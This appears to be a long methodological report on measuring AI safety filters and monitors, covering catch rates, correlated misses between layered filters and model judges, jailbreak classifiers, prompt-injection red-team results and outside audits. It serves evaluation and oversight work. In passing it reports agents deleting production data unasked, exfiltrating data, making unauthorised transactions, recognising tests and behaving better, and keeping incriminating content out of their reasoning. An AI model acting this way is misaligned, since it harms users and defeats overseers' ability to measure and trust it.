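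The chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the classifier's 80 confirmed misses. The study reports the other three as 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, but they are 3.75% of the confirmed misses.

To look for cases the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing its labels. Six involved suicide or self-harm risk. The judge had flagged all six, so the 95% interval for its catch rate is 54% to 100%. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six as well. The study concludes that at most about 0.5% of all conversations involve risk without crisis resources. But because the sample included only six risk conversations, the chatbot could still fail to offer resources in up to about 39% of such conversations.

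One user described self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours. The safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly. A second detector given only those messages would probably have missed them too.

### User reports and incident logs

Each confirmed user report of a failure that the filter let through gives the developer a miss it would otherwise have had to find by sampling. If the chatbot's filter caught 1,500 failures and users report 60 that it missed, its catch rate is at most 1,500 / 1,560, or 96%. Publishing 96% as the catch rate would assume that users report every miss, which is the same mistake people make with Meta's proactive rate.

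User reports are an unreliable measure of what a filter missed. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, and that some users wanted to see the forbidden content. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with prevalence. Users of AI systems may also not know that anything went wrong. For example, someone who receives a plausible but wrong medicine dose has no reason to complain.

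Incident logs over-represent the kinds of failure people already look for. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tests AI code reviewers on vulnerabilities found by outside researchers for a reward, by hired security testers, and by a company's own engineers. It warns that each source tends to reveal some types of vulnerability more than others, and that the test set inherits those biases. An AI reviewer could find every vulnerability in the test set and still miss a type that none of the three groups usually notices.

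### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement about auto mode also compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used auto mode. The company's safety system had flagged all of them for review, and they came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data. A model rated how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

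If the ratings are accurate, flagged auto mode sessions were less likely to contain serious unintended harm. Anthropic goes further and suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. That also depends on how often the safety system flags each kind of session, which the announcement does not report. Suppose it flags auto mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because they run longer:

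| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Auto mode would then have a slightly higher rate of harmful sessions, even though a smaller percentage of its flagged sessions were harmful. The two rates would be equal if the system flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often. The table's figures also depend on the safety system catching the same share of harmful sessions in both modes. If it misses more in auto mode, the true rate there is higher.

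Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions either. With 1,000 in each group, a difference of 63 harmful sessions to 24 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but with 100 in each, a difference of six to two easily could. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, but every level uses the same flagged sessions, so this doesn't address any of these problems.

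Randomly assigning new accounts to a mode would remove the differences between users, and labelling a random sample of unflagged sessions would show what the safety system missed. At rates like those in the table, 10,000 randomly chosen sessions in each mode would include only six or seven harmful ones, so Anthropic would need to use much larger samples or sample the riskiest sessions more heavily.

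## Combining the failure rate with the catch rate

A developer who knows how often a model fails and what share of the failures a filter stops can estimate how often failures reach users:

residual rate = failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

To see when this is exact, suppose a model produces N outputs, F of which are failures, and the filter stops C of those failures. The remaining failures, as a share of all outputs, are:

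(F − C) / N = (F / N) × (F − C) / F = (F / N) × (1 − C / F)

F / N is the failure rate and C / F is the catch rate. F cancels when the two are multiplied because both fractions count the same failures by this model in this use. If the developer measures the catch rate on other failures and gets c′ when the true rate is c, the estimated residual rate is too low by failure rate × (c′ − c).

The catch rate in the formula has to include failures that the filter never checks. With coverage and recognition (the catch rate among the failures it does check) written separately, the formula becomes:

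residual rate = failure rate × (1 − coverage) + failure rate × coverage × (1 − recognition)

In the earlier example of a voice feature that the filter doesn't check, the unchecked errors are 0.5% and the errors the filter checks but misses are 0.15%, so even a filter that recognised every error it checked would leave the 0.5%.

These rates are shares of all outputs, and dividing them by the share that the filter lets through gives the rate among released outputs. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the 27 unsafe images that the filters missed are 0.87% of all images produced, but 1.10% of those left after removing the blocked ones. If the filters also blocked acceptable images, the second figure would be higher. The rate among all outputs is better for comparing filters, because blocking more good outputs doesn't change it, while the rate among released outputs is better for a user who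 wants to know the chance that an answer they received is wrong.

### When the real failures are harder to catch

Suppose the filter for medicine doses catches 96% of obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high, but only 56% of subtle ones, such as a normal adult dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The developer tests it on 1,000 known errors, 85% of them obvious, and gets a catch rate of 90% (0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 56%). The chatbot's 2,000 real errors, however, are half subtle. A better model then replaces it and makes only 1,000 errors in the same number of answers, 900 of them subtle:

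| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Filter stops | Reach users | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 850 | 150 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Current model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,520 | 480 | 76% |
| Better model | 100 | 900 | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Using the 90% catch rate from the test set, the developer would expect 200 errors to reach users from the current model and 100 from the better one. The actual numbers are 480 and 400. The better model makes half as many errors, but only a sixth fewer reach users.

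The filter would have stopped most of the errors that the better model avoids. The model makes 900 fewer obvious errors, which prevents 36 from reaching users, and 100 fewer subtle errors, which prevents 44. Avoiding one subtle error therefore helps users as much as avoiding 11 obvious ones.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. As the writing models got stronger, the checkers rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers, partly because surface errors such as self-contradictions became rarer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at identifying errors made by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors made by the other two. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that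 omissions were the hardest kind of error for both people and models to detect, since a reader has to notice something that isn't there. An answer about a drug dose that leaves out a dangerous interaction may be harder to catch than one that contradicts itself.

These studies used general-purpose models as checkers, so they don't show how far a particular filter's catch rate would fall. A developer can estimate that by sorting a sample of the new model's real failures into kinds and weighting the filter's catch rate for each kind by how common it is in the sample. The estimate will be wrong if the new model's subtle errors are harder to catch than the subtle errors in the test set. Running the filter directly on the new failures avoids this problem.

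### A safeguard that helped one model more than another

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains a similar pattern. In its adversarial workplace tests, agents used email, sales software and other applications under ambiguous instructions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to stop and ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase. These are the overall rates of misaligned outcomes:

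| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

If the policy had helped Astra as much as it helped Sol, Astra's rate with the policy would have been about 1.4%, less than half the measured 3.0%.

The policy is an instruction to the agent, not a filter, so these reductions aren't catch rates. Astra's remaining failures may be subtler, such as not realising that an action needs approval. But OpenAI also trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow such a policy, so Astra may already ask for approval without the instruction. Chance may also play a part, which can't be checked because the table has no case counts.

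The policy also helped Astra less than Sol within OpenAI's individual categories, so a different mix of failures can't fully explain the gap. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by 81% for Sol and 37% for Astra, and unauthorised external communication by 35% for Sol and 18% for Astra. Data exfiltration fell by 38% for Sol but rose slightly for Astra.

### Two filters together

Developers often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. The share of failures that get past both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second filter's miss rate on the failures that the first one missed. Suppose the first filter misses 10% of all failures, the second misses 20%, and either can block an output. If the filters' misses are independent, the second also misses 20% of the failures that got past the first, so 2% of all failures get past both. If those failures are harder for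 the second filter than the rest, more than 2% get past both.

Without that assumption, the two miss rates only give a range. Both filters can't miss more failures than the better one misses alone, so the upper bound is 10%. The lower bound is zero, because the filters might miss entirely different failures. In symbols, with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ share that both miss ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

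The bounds change if the system blocks an output only when both filters flag it, as in Anthropic's two-stage filter for coding agents. A failure then gets through if either filter misses it:

| System blocks when | Misses if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter flags | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Both filters flag | 28% | 20% | 30% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two filters that check the same input, when either can block it. With ρ for the correlation between their misses:

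share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

In this example, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the share from 2% to 5.6%. The correlation can't exceed about 0.67, at which point the share reaches its upper bound of 10%.

Two filters' misses can be correlated simply because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose the developer adds a second dose filter that also catches 96% of obvious errors and 56% of subtle ones, and that the two filters work independently within each kind. About 195 of the current model's 2,000 errors would then get past both: about two obvious errors (4% × 4% of 1,000) and 194 subtle ones (44% × 44% of 1,000). Multiplying the filters' overall miss rates (24% × 24%) would give only about 115. If the second filter missed exactly the same errors as the first, all 480 errors that the first misses would still reach users.

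### Correlated errors between language models

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of filters on 560 written examples of agent actions that a filter should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. Multiplying those rates predicts that 1.1% would get past both judges, but 5.2% did, nearly five times as many. When Yang paired one of these judges with a set of 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone, 1.3% got past both, close to the predicted 1.4%.

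Rules that match text and models that interpret it may fail for different reasons, which would make them a better pair than two models. However, the 1.3% is only seven actions, and Yang's planned statistical test did not establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in one part of the data, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules weren't designed for. Nobody in the study adapted attacks to the filters, so the results don't show how well any pair would work against adapted attacks.

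A filter's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other filters. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The results also depended on how Yang counted uncertain verdicts. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% assuming the reviewer stopped all 47, and 9.8% assuming there was no reviewer.

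Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Putting that into the formula for effective sample size used earlier for clustered cases gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. People disagree on many of these questions, so nine models checking medicine doses against a reference might do better.

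Errors seem to be more strongly correlated among more accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If a developer upgrades both a chatbot and the model that checks it, the chatbot could therefore make fewer errors while the checker catches a smaller share of them.

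The correlation can be even stronger when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the model had written it itself, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a checker that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

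### Testing with the filter on and off

Multiplying separate measurements also combines their uncertainty. Suppose the developer measured the 2% failure rate on 100,000 answers but tested the filter on only 50 of the real errors, and the filter missed 12. The estimated residual rate is 0.48%, with a 95% interval from about 0.29% to 0.79%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from testing the filter on so few errors.

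A more reliable approach is to measure the residual rate directly:

1. The developer draws a random sample of real tasks and runs each one in a test environment, once with all the filters off and once with them on.
2. Each run continues to its end, including anything the model does after a block.
3. Graders label the final results without knowing whether the filters were on.
4. The share of runs with a failure when the filters are on is the residual rate.
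5. One minus that share divided by the share with the filters off is the reduction that the whole system achieves.

With 10,000 dose questions, the developer would expect about 200 wrong answers with the filter off and 48 with it on, a reduction of 76% (interval roughly 67% to 82%). To measure much rarer failures, the developer would need far more tasks or a sample with a higher share of difficult ones.

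This test includes the effects of coverage and correlated misses without estimating either separately. It also includes changes in the model's behaviour, which matter most for agents. A catch rate for single actions doesn't measure what an agent does after a block. Anthropic's coding agent can try again, and the system stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent kept trying the same dangerous action and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, it would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. If it switched to a safe route after the first block, that block would be enough to prevent the dangerous action.

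Testing each layer alone can also understate how many acceptable requests a system refuses. In a test of seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a false refusal rate of 60% from the separate results but measured 83% when all seven ran together. The calculation also understated the residual rate in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

Turning a filter off for real users would expose them to the failures it normally stops, so developers should run the comparison in a test environment. They can also test a new filter on real traffic in "shadow" mode, where it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. This gives a realistic flag rate but can't show how users or agents would have responded to a block.

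### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filters check both the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

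Anthropic has summarised this result with two nearly identical percentages that have different denominators. The 2025 announcement says the protected system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts. That is a share of all attempts (100% − 4.4% = 95.6%), including the 14% that Claude refused without the classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 successor, says the first classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have succeeded (1 − 4.4/86 = 94.9%).

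The two figures are close only because the model failed so often without classifiers. If a safer model had failed on 10% of the prompts without classifiers and 4.4% with them, the system would still have refused 95.6% of the prompts, but the classifiers would have stopped only 56% of those the model failed on.

Anthropic measured the classifiers' effect on ordinary users in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic reports that the successor requires about 1% more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries in a month of use, which it describes as an 87% drop.

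The new system probably does interrupt fewer people, but the 87% is not a reliable measure of the improvement because the two figures behind it measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the 0.05% as the share of traffic that the new system flagged in shadow mode, which includes any correct flags. The 0.38 points are the difference between refusal rates with the old classifiers on and off, from a sample too small to measure it well.

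People paid to attack the new system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for a version of the older design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions. The new system's rate per attempt was almost four times lower, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the new one. Most attempts were steps in a search for an attack that works, so one in 198,000 isn't a miss rate. The 2026 announcement gives no new figure directly comparable to the fall from 86% to 4.4%.

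### Expected counts and severity

Multiplying the residual rate by the number of outputs gives the expected number of failures that reach users:

expected failures = number of outputs × residual rate

If the chatbot answers a million dose questions a month, a residual rate of 0.48% means 4,800 wrong answers reach users. At the 0.20% calculated from the test set, the count would be 2,000. False alarms also scale with volume, so a flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million conversations.

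The total doesn't show how much harm the errors do. Suppose the errors divide by severity as in the earlier example, and the filter misses half of those that could injure the patient but smaller shares of the others:

| Kind of error | Errors per million answers | Miss rate | Reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rounding | 15,000 | 22% | 3,300 |
| Less effective treatment | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
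| Possible injury | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Total | 20,000 | 24% | 4,800 |

To combine the rows, a developer has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If rounding counts as 0, less effective treatment as 1 and possible injury as 50, the filter cuts the weighted total from 54,000 to 26,000. It stops 76% of errors but prevents only 52% of the weighted harm. A different weight for injuries would give a different percentage, so developers should publish the separate rows along with any weighted total.

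The expected number of the most severe failures may depend mostly on failures the test was too small to detect. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity level 3 and never at level 4. That is about 630 level 3 flags per million similar tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 430 to 880. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 55 per million for level 4. If one level 4 failure were as bad as 100 at level 3, those 55 would be almost nine times as bad as all the expected level 3 flags combined. But the test can't distinguish a level 4 rate of 55 per million from zero.

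## Checking the figures before publication

A developer can understand every formula for combining error rates and still publish a wrong figure. Someone may have tested last month's filter, divided by the wrong total or picked the most flattering of several definitions. These checks, in roughly the order a developer would make them, each catch a different kind of error:

| Check | Error it catches |
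|---|---|
| Write down the definitions and the analysis before seeing results | Choosing whichever version of the figure looks best |
| Confirm that the tested model, settings and filter match the release | Measuring a different product |
| Keep a test set that nobody has tuned against | Mistaking fixes for known cases for a general improvement |
| Have people relabel a sample without seeing the first labels | Grading mistakes |
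| Recompute every percentage from the raw data | Slips in arithmetic, copying and denominators |
| Vary the doubtful assumptions | A result that depends on a guess |
| Have outsiders repeat the test | Mistakes that insiders share or would rather not find |
| Set a date for the next measurement | Figures that no longer describe the product |

### Before the results come in

The dose chatbot's failure rate was 2%, 0.5% or 0.1%, depending on which errors the pharmacists counted. Any of the three could be reasonable, but a developer who sees all three before choosing will be tempted by the lowest. To prevent this, a plan written before the developer sees the results should state what counts as a failure, the category, the unit, the number of cases and how graders will settle disagreements.

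The plan also has to cover runs that don't finish. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, 50 of them time out, and 19 of the other 950 end in failure. The failure rate is 2.0% if the developer drops the timeouts and 6.9% if they count as failures. Dropping them may be right when a network fault caused them, but not when the agent got stuck in a loop after damaging something.

Developers who find a real mistake in the plan after seeing the results should correct it and disclose both versions. The OpenAI team that forecast failures in ChatGPT traffic did this.

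### The tested product and the released one

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. According to the card's change log, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, on September 22 because the original runs were misconfigured. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. OpenAI didn't describe the misconfiguration or give the old scores in the log entry, so readers who had used those scores can't tell from the log how much difference the error made.

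Recording versions and settings makes mistakes easier to find. For Trajectory Labs' prompt injection test, Anthropic names the exact releases of both coding agents and the date, July 17. It also notes that OpenAI released a new version of its Auto-review mode the week before the announcement, which could change the results. The 5.83% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have been out of date when Anthropic published it. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions.

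Writers can also apply the figures to products that nobody tested. In late October Anthropic started making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, and it added a note to the August announcement saying that the data apply only to Claude Code. The 89% catch rate on planted commands therefore doesn't apply to the other apps. Even within Claude Code, users can write rules that allow particular commands, and most of these rules take effect before the classifier. Auto mode suspends only rules broad enough to allow any code to run, so a test with default settings doesn't show how much the classifier covers for a user with many narrow rules.

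The most basic check is whether the filter is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no records to show that the filters were off.

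Coverage on those platforms was zero, and no test of the classifier itself would have revealed this. A developer can look for such gaps by regularly testing every route into the model with a prompt that the filter should block.

Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from attack exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 rarely fails to flag misuse. Anthropic also corrected its February assessment, which had ignored these platforms, and now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

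### A test set nobody has tuned against

Developers improve a filter by studying the failures it missed, so its score on those failures can rise even if it does no better on new ones. The same thing happens when they choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 200 failures, and each version has a true miss rate of 10%. If chance affects each version separately, the best of them will miss only about 12 of the 200, or 6%, but it will still miss 10% of new failures.

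A held-out set is a set of cases that the developer keeps out of this process until the end. Apollo Research's two-week pilot with auto mode used one. Apollo first gave Anthropic a separate set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On the held-out attacks, as described earlier, the new version caught about half of the old misses and lost about 2% of the old catches. For 1,000 held-out attacks and a starting miss rate of 12%, the result would look like this:

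| | Old version caught | Old version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version catches | 862 | 60 | 922 |
| New version misses | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The miss rate would fall from 12% to 7.8%. Anthropic reports a fall from 12% to 7%, but that combines the held-out attacks with the ones it had worked on. The held-out rate alone would be a better guide to new attacks, but Anthropic doesn't publish that rate or the number of attacks in either set.

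Anthropic couldn't have written a fix for each held-out attack, so the improvement must carry over to attacks it hadn't seen. But Apollo wrote both sets, probably with similar methods, so the result is good evidence about other attacks of the kind Apollo writes and weaker evidence about attacks written by anyone else. In general, a fixed set of attacks understates what attackers can achieve when they adapt to the filter.

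The 7% miss rate applies to the test attacks, which were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. The rate in ordinary use is not necessarily lower. Before these changes, auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions that Anthropic had collected, compared with 12% in Apollo's tests. Those misses mostly involved misjudged consent, and knowing whether a repository is public does little to solve that problem.

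Even the direction of the change may differ. If m is the old miss rate and the same proportions apply, the new one is:

new miss rate = 0.5 × m + 0.02 × (1 − m)

The new version is better only if m is above about 3.8%. For a kind of failure that the old version missed 2% of the time, the miss rate would rise to about 3%.

A held-out set stops being held out once developers use its results to change the system, or once it leaks into training data. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 write a review of the company's August risk report. According to The Next Web, the review described repeated failures of a mechanism for keeping data out of training, and said that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. One defence is to let someone else hold the data. NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation gives models "blind data" to process (Defense One, 2026). Its first tasks involve analysing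 images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

OpenAI uses a partial version of this approach in its jailbreak tests. A model that was not used to generate Astra's training data wrote half of the attack prompts. Publishing the results for the two halves separately would show how much of Astra's resistance carries over to an unfamiliar attacker.

### When a model recognises the test

A new test set doesn't help if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves better as a result. Let r be the share of test cases that a model recognises, f its usual failure rate and g its failure rate when it recognises a test:

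measured rate = (1 − r) × f + r × g

If a model recognises 60% of the cases, never fails on those and fails on 5% of the rest, the measured rate is 2%, but customers would see 5%. Adding more cases of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around 2%.

OpenAI reports in the Astra card that models often recognise tests. For that reason, Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, gave low rates of misbehaviour little weight. One of OpenAI's measures, "verbalized metagaming", counts cases in which a model writes in its reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised this part of the card to stress that the measure covers only what the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A fall in the count could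 therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

A developer can publish the failure rate with and without the cases where the model showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested, as OpenAI did in its simulation of coding tasks. This helps only if the signs are reliable. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since the most artificial scenarios are often the most extreme.

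Behaviour in real use provides a separate check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based its confidence partly on the weeks the public had already spent using the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also asked for a deeper study of how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe".

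### Relabelling, recomputing and varying the assumptions

To check the labels, new reviewers grade a random sample without seeing the original labels or knowing which model produced each output. The sample has to include outputs that passed. Suppose reviewers recheck 300 of the 2,000 chatbot answers labeled wrong and 300 of the 98,000 labeled good. They overturn 30 of the "wrong" labels and one of the "good" ones. Scaled up to all the answers, these corrections remove 200 failures and add about 327, so the one overturned pass changes the failure count more than the 30 overturned failures do.

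One case in 300 is too few for a precise estimate, so the number of overlooked failures could be anywhere from about 8 to 1,800. A check of this size can reveal that the grader has misunderstood a rule, but correcting the failure rate for the grader's mistakes takes far more labels.

A check that takes less work is to have someone who didn't produce the figures recalculate every percentage from the raw labels. Readers can do a rough version with published numbers, because a percentage of a known number of cases has to correspond to a whole count. For the 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the published 5.83% and 19.03% correspond to 42 successes in Auto-review mode and 137 in Full Access mode. The 6.6% miss rate for the first stage of auto mode fails this test, as shown earlier. That doesn't prove the rate is wrong, but the developer should explain what was counted.

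The next check is to change each doubtful assumption and see how far the result moves. The dose chatbot's residual rate was 0.20%, assuming that pharmacists found every error, that the filter checks every answer and that real errors are as easy to catch as those in the test set:

| Assumption changed | Failure rate | Catch rate | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 90% | 0.20% |
| Pharmacists overlooked a fifth of the errors | 2.5% | 90% | 0.25% |
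| Half of the real errors are subtle | 2% | 76% | 0.48% |
| A quarter of the errors bypass the filter | 2% | 67.5% | 0.65% |
| All three | 2.5% | 57% | 1.08% |

The figure in the last row is more than five times the figure in the first. The table also helps the developer decide what to investigate. Coverage makes the largest difference, and engineers can often determine it in an afternoon by tracing which features send their answers through the filter. If they can't, the developer should publish the range instead of 0.20%.

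### Guidance and what developers report

Outsiders can check or repeat a test only if the developer publishes enough about it, and standards for this are new. In January 2026 NIST issued a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. It covers defining objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft and invited comments until March 31, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation goal.

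A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has a narrower scope. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or tests in which people or programs attack a system's safeguards. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents, including NIST's draft. A developer that followed it closely could still have little guidance on measuring a filter's catch rate under attack.

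NIST's separate work on mixed models, described earlier, deals with uncertainty. It is intended for both buyers and testers of AI systems, but buyers can use such methods only when developers publish the underlying counts.

A single document may report some results in more detail than others. The Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts but no case counts for its workplace tests. Anthropic's August announcement gives exact counts for its paid testers but not for the flagged sessions. Messing's finding about standard errors suggests that even published intervals can be too narrow.

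### What outside reviewers test

An outside review can mean that accountants checked a company's arithmetic, that researchers questioned its reasoning, or that someone ran the test again. Each kind of review catches different errors, and a company that announces an "independent review" may have had only one kind.

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. The result appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*. EY concluded that Meta had designed its internal controls suitably and calculated the figures fairly, in all material respects, under criteria Meta had specified. Such an audit can catch a broken database query, a missing week of data or a total that staff changed by hand.

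EY gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on whether its reviewers had labelled content correctly. The audit also did not test whether each figure was a good measure of what readers care about. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech that quarter was 95.9%, which means that Facebook found 95.9% of the hate speech it acted on before users reported it. Meta's report describes this metric as an indicator of how effectively it detected violations. EY's opinion supports the calculation, but the rate could be the same if Facebook had removed only 5% of all hate speech.

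Meta's counting rules show the same limit. If Meta removes a post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content on Facebook but one on Instagram. An auditor can confirm that staff followed both rules, but comparing the two services' totals would still be misleading. EY notes that different acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

Unlike an accountant applying a company's own criteria, METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report examined whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out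 misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't have found a misconfigured test or a miscounted table that the report didn't mention. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

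Such reviews can lead to revisions. METR (2026) found in May that a section of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and listed the differences between the two.

Only repeating a test checks the measurement itself. Ji and colleagues did this most independently for auto mode, writing their own tasks and judging the results themselves. They found a much higher miss rate, which showed how much the catch rate depends on the tasks. Trajectory Labs also ran its own test, but Anthropic commissioned that test and published the results.

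Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on auditors in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard to apply. The field can't develop such a standard if outsiders have to trust the judgement of whoever saw the evidence. This is less of a problem for error rates in ordinary use, because pharmacists can usually agree on whether a dose is wrong, and statisticians know how to estimate a catch rate from a random sample. The objection applies fully to a developer's claim that its monitor would catch a model trying to deceive it.

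### Withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

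The first report under such access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a commercial reason rather than a security one. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

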